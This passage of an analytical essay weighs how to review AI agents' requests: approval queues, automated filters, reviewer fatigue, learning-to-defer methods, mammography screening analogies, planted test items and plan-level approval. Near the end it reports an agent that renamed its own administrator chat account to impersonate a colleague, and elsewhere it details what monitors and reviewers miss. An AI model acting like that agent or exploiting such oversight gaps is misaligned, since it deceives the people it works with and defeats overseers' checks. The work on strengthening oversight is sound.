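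| | Reviewers | Catch rate 17% falling to 5% | Catch rate 80% falling to 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap, no filter | 4 | 6.2% | 44% |
| Cap of 50, overflow released at random | 4 | 1.7% | 8% |
| Cap of 50, every request reviewed | 40 | 17% | 80% |
| Filter picks 200, 50 for each reviewer | 4 | 15.3% | 72% |
| Filter blocks its 200 without asking anyone | 0 | 90% | 90% |

Once the company has this filter, a fully staffed cap is very poor value. The 36 extra reviewers would raise the share caught by only 1.7 percentage points, so each additional catch would take more than 1,000 reviewer-days, or about $420,000.

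Even a weaker filter beats the uncapped queue once the 200 include the break-even share from the previous section (36% or 55%). Reaching 36% takes a d′ of about 0.9, slightly more than the 0.8 estimated for Anthropic's testers.

The remaining tenth of the dangerous requests, about one every five days, run without review. Spot checks would hardly ever find them. Only one in 9,000 of the released requests is dangerous, so a reviewer who checked 50 a day and caught 17% of the dangerous ones would find one about every four working years.

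But in the table, the filter's misses are a smaller problem than the reviewers' mistaken approvals. Of the 1.8 dangerous requests a day that the filter picks out, the weaker reviewers approve 1.5. Automatically blocking all 200 requests it picks out each day would stop all 1.8, but would also refuse about 198 harmless ones. Anthropic chose automatic blocking for its classifier, which stopped 89% of the dangerous commands in the tester study.

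A better filter also helps more if it blocks requests itself than if the weaker reviewers make the final decision. In a two-week pilot with the safety company Apollo Research, Anthropic gave the classifier more context about the systems it was protecting, and the share of synthetic attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. In the example, if the filter picked out 95% of the dangerous requests instead of 90%, the weaker reviewers would catch 16.2% of all dangerous requests instead of 15.3%. If the filter blocked requests itself, the same improvement would halve the number of dangerous requests that got through.

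### Would reviewers do better with a higher base rate?

The filter raises the base rate that reviewers see from 0.1% to 0.9%, which might weaken the prevalence effect. The example does not include this possible benefit.

Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening*, tested a much larger change. Three radiologists reread 758 old mammograms, half of them from women who received a cancer diagnosis within two years. They caught 81% of the cancers, while the radiologists who had read the same images in ordinary screening caught 61%. Their false alarm rate was 33%, compared with 2% in ordinary screening.

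A lower decision threshold can't be the whole explanation, because d′ also fell, from about 2.4 to 1.3. The study radiologists had no earlier images or patient histories, which probably made the task harder. A filter that leaves 110 harmless requests for each dangerous one also changes the mix far less than a test set in which half the cases are cancers. The direction of the effect is probably right, but its size in an approval queue is unknown.

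### Simulated reviewers who tire

The simulation by Turan described in the previous section assumes the following fatigue curve:

reviewer's catch rate = 1 − 0.02 × (reviews beyond capacity), but never below 0.2

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. The catch rate then falls by two percentage points with each further review, until it reaches 20% at the 65th and stays there. Turan tried capacities of 10, 25 and 50. The best share of actions to send to the reviewer was 64% at capacities of 10 and 25, and 72% at 50. With a capacity of 50, 22% of dangerous actions got through when the guard sent 72% of actions to the reviewer, and 39% got through when it sent everything.

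These percentages shouldn't guide a real queue. By Turan's own labels, 83 of the 125 actions were dangerous, so a guard that sent only a tenth of the actions to a person would have let most of the dangerous ones through. The curve is also optimistic about reviewers, since even the exhausted simulated reviewer catches a larger share than Anthropic's testers did early in a session. Turan presents the results as a reason to run a human study.

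Computer scientists have studied the same trade-off under the name "learning to defer". In the standard version, a model hands a case to a person whenever the person is more likely than the model to be right. Most of this work treats the person's accuracy as fixed. Turan cites one method, DeCCaF, that limits how many cases each expert can take but still assumes constant error rates.

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) models an expert whose accuracy depends on workload. The simulated expert's accuracy rises during a warm-up, peaks, then declines along an S-shaped curve, and recovers only between sessions. The system learns when to use the expert, up to a set number of cases. On image-classification tasks, it was more accurate than earlier methods that used the expert equally often. However, those methods assumed the expert's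 accuracy was constant, so testing them with an expert who tires favored the new system.

In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) based some of their simulated experts on the accuracy curves of real people who had labeled pictures of animals and vehicles. Nine of those people became less accurate by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of a session, even though they had passed the attention checks. The system tracks whether the expert's recent answers were right and sends the expert fewer cases when they weren't.

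An approval queue rarely provides that feedback. Each of the four reviewers sees a dangerous request about once every two days, and a miss may never be discovered.

The choice of agent also affects how much review is needed. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran 16 agent systems on 750 audits of patient records and sent an audit to human review when the agent stated low confidence. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were about equally accurate on their own (72.8% and 72.5%). To reach 76% reliability, GPT-5.4 needed review of 39.2% of its audits and Sonnet 5 needed review of 29.6%, because Sonnet 5's stated confidence better predicted its mistakes.

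The agents in that study were real, but the reviewers were an assumption. Chatrath and colleagues calculated

reliability = share accepted × accuracy of accepted work + share reviewed × reviewers' accuracy

and set the reviewers' accuracy at 90%, however many cases they handled. If reviewers were right less often than the agent on the cases they received, more review would lower reliability. Stated confidence can also be useless for sorting. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only five different confidence values, and it met the target only when people reviewed every case.

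### Less reading and more cancers found in Sweden

The best evidence from people is a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) describe the AI-supported procedure in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. The AI system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each mammogram that scored 1–9, and two read each one that scored 10. Radiologists saw the scores, and on mammograms that scored 8 or more, they also saw marks on suspicious areas.

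The interim results showed 44.3% fewer readings with AI support, and the full trial showed a similar reduction. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that radiologists made 61,248 readings with AI support and 109,692 without it. They found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, so they found more than twice as many per reading with AI. False alarms were about equally common in both groups.

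*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added two years of follow-up. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% without it (p = 0.031). Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but the confidence interval runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise.

The higher catch rate may overstate the benefit. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but the published rates imply only 11 fewer cancers diagnosed between screenings (82 in the AI group and 93 in the other). Some of the other additional cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm.

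The trial shows that AI support can cut reading volume without reducing detection. It doesn't show that reading less made radiologists more accurate, since they also had the AI's scores and marks to help them. Every mammogram still had a human reader, whereas the filter in the example lets 90% of requests run without human review.

A Spanish trial came closer to that arrangement. In *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), scans from 31,301 women went through ordinary double reading and, in parallel, a procedure in which AI passed low-risk scans as normal and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. The AI procedure reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6% and found 15.2% more cancers. It also recalled 14.8% more women, which failed the trial's test for an acceptable recall rate.

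*AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study* calculates from Norwegian data that such a filter could have left the lower-risk 71% of mammograms unread while missing 21 of the 688 cancers found at screening, or 3.1%. That count excludes cancers the radiologists themselves missed.

### Do filters and people miss the same things?

AI often misses the same cancers that radiologists miss. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, an AI system gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening but only 44.5% of those diagnosed between screenings. Some of the cancers diagnosed between screenings were probably invisible or absent at the time of the mammogram. The overlap is far from complete, though. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*,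 Google's system flagged 25% of the cancers diagnosed between screenings.

How much the overlap matters depends on the reviewers' job. If they review only what the filter sends them, shared blind spots help, because the filter rarely withholds anything they would have caught. Anthropic's classifier blocked 137 of the 143 commands that testers caught. If the filter in the example overlapped with its reviewers to the same degree, the reviewers would catch 16.3% of dangerous requests instead of 15.3%.

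The objection is strong when people serve as a backup for the filter. The dangerous requests the filter lets through tend to be the hardest to recognize (Anthropic's testers caught only 5% of those its classifier allowed), so even the estimate of one catch every four working years was optimistic. In that case, the money may be better spent on a second automated check built differently from the first.

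Showing reviewers the filter's verdict can make their mistakes more alike. When the radiologists in Al-Bazzaz's study reread the mammograms with AI results, they caught 16 cancers they had missed before and missed 39 they had caught. Their false alarm rate fell from 33% to 14%, and d′ rose from about 1.3 to 1.75, so they were better overall at telling cancer from non-cancer even though they caught fewer cancers. A company that mainly wants independent judgment could ask reviewers to decide before they see the filter's score.

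### Planting test items in the queue

Many countries require airports to insert fake threats into baggage X-rays, as in the session-length study. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the system, in which screeners who spot a fake learn immediately that it was a test, and those whose monthly scores fall too low must retrain. In the paper's experiments with people, scattered test items ("probes") improved detection of rare targets.

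An approval queue could use the same method safely, with fake prompts like those in Anthropic's tester study. Planting one request in every 50 would use 2% of the reviewers' time. The planted requests would make up for that time if they raised the reviewers' catch rate on real requests from 17% to about 17.4%.

Planted items would also measure the catch rate, which is hard to estimate from real requests. With one planted item per reviewer per day, after 50 working days the company would know its team's catch rate to within about five percentage points and an individual reviewer's rate to within about ten. If the software placed the items at random times of day, the results would also show whether reviewers get worse as the day goes on, and would supply the feedback that Mou's system needs.

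Unconvincing fakes would undermine both uses. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, warn that visible artifacts and implausible scenarios can make the inserted threats look unrealistic. Reviewers might then learn to recognize the tests without getting better at detecting real threats.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes planting flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, across all agent activity and counting how many get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. This would reveal what the monitors miss as well as what the reviewers miss. According to the paper, less than 0.01% of agent activity reaches dedicated human safety review, so tests confined to the human queue would leave out almost all of it.

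### A second reviewer for the same request

If two people reviewed each of the 200 filtered requests and either could block it, they would catch 1 − 0.83², or 31%, of the dangerous ones they saw, provided their misses were independent. The company's overall catch rate would rise from 15.3% to 28%, but it would need eight reviewers instead of four. Each extra catch would take about 16 reviewer-days and cost about $6,300, less than a tenth of what an extra catch costs under the fully staffed cap without a filter.

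Real pairs of reviewers probably gain less. In the Dutch screening study, second readers raised the number of cancers found by 13%. If two readers each caught 73% of cancers, as the English first readers did, and their misses were independent, the second would raise the number found by 27%. The two countries' figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that real pairs get about half the theoretical gain. In the example, that would mean catching about 22% of dangerous requests, at roughly $12,600 per extra catch.

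The original four reviewers could also check the riskiest 100 requests twice instead of all 200 once. With independent reviewers, this catches more dangerous requests if the riskiest 100 contain at least half of them. If the second reviewer adds only half as much as an independent one would, those 100 would have to contain about 64% of the dangerous requests.

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites German data in which screening detected only 70–72% of cancers even with two readers. It also describes a study by Dembrower and colleagues in which AI acted as an independent third reader. The radiologists couldn't see the AI's results, and any scan above a set risk score went to a group discussion even if both radiologists had passed it. The three readers together did better than conventional reading.

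Following up on flags can take more time than the second reading. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, estimate that reading every Norwegian screening mammogram twice takes radiologists 6.5 working years annually, so replacing one reader with AI would save about 3.3. If the change also raised the recall rate from 3.2% to 5.5%, the extra examinations would take 4.6 working years. A false alarm in an approval queue takes less time to resolve, but someone still has to investigate it.

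### Approving the plan instead of each step

A reviewer who sees an agent's whole plan can judge how the steps fit together. At the company in the example, 2,000 requests come from about 640 agent sessions. If each session had one plan, reviewers could spend about 94 seconds on each plan in the time they now spend on 30-second reviews. People also seem more willing to object to plans than to single requests. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, though perhaps often over matters of taste.

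Many failures start early. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced 95 failed runs by teams of agents back to the first mistake, which came a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 37 runs, the first mistake arose while the agents were setting the task's scope or deciding what to do, and a plan review might have caught some of those. In the other 58, it arose during execution or later.

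Most of those runs had failed to complete a task rather than done anything dangerous. An AI model annotated the records and rated its confidence as medium for most of them. The study shows where mistakes begin, but it didn't test whether a person reading the plan would have noticed them.

One of Wang's examples shows what a plan can leave out. An agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code, then download it and start a server. The agent was logged in to the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and waited for a reply until the run ended. A reviewer who had approved the plan would have had no reason to expect the change to the account. Plan review would therefore also need a check on actions that depart from the plan, and no published experiment appears to compare plan review plus such a check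 with step-by-step approval.
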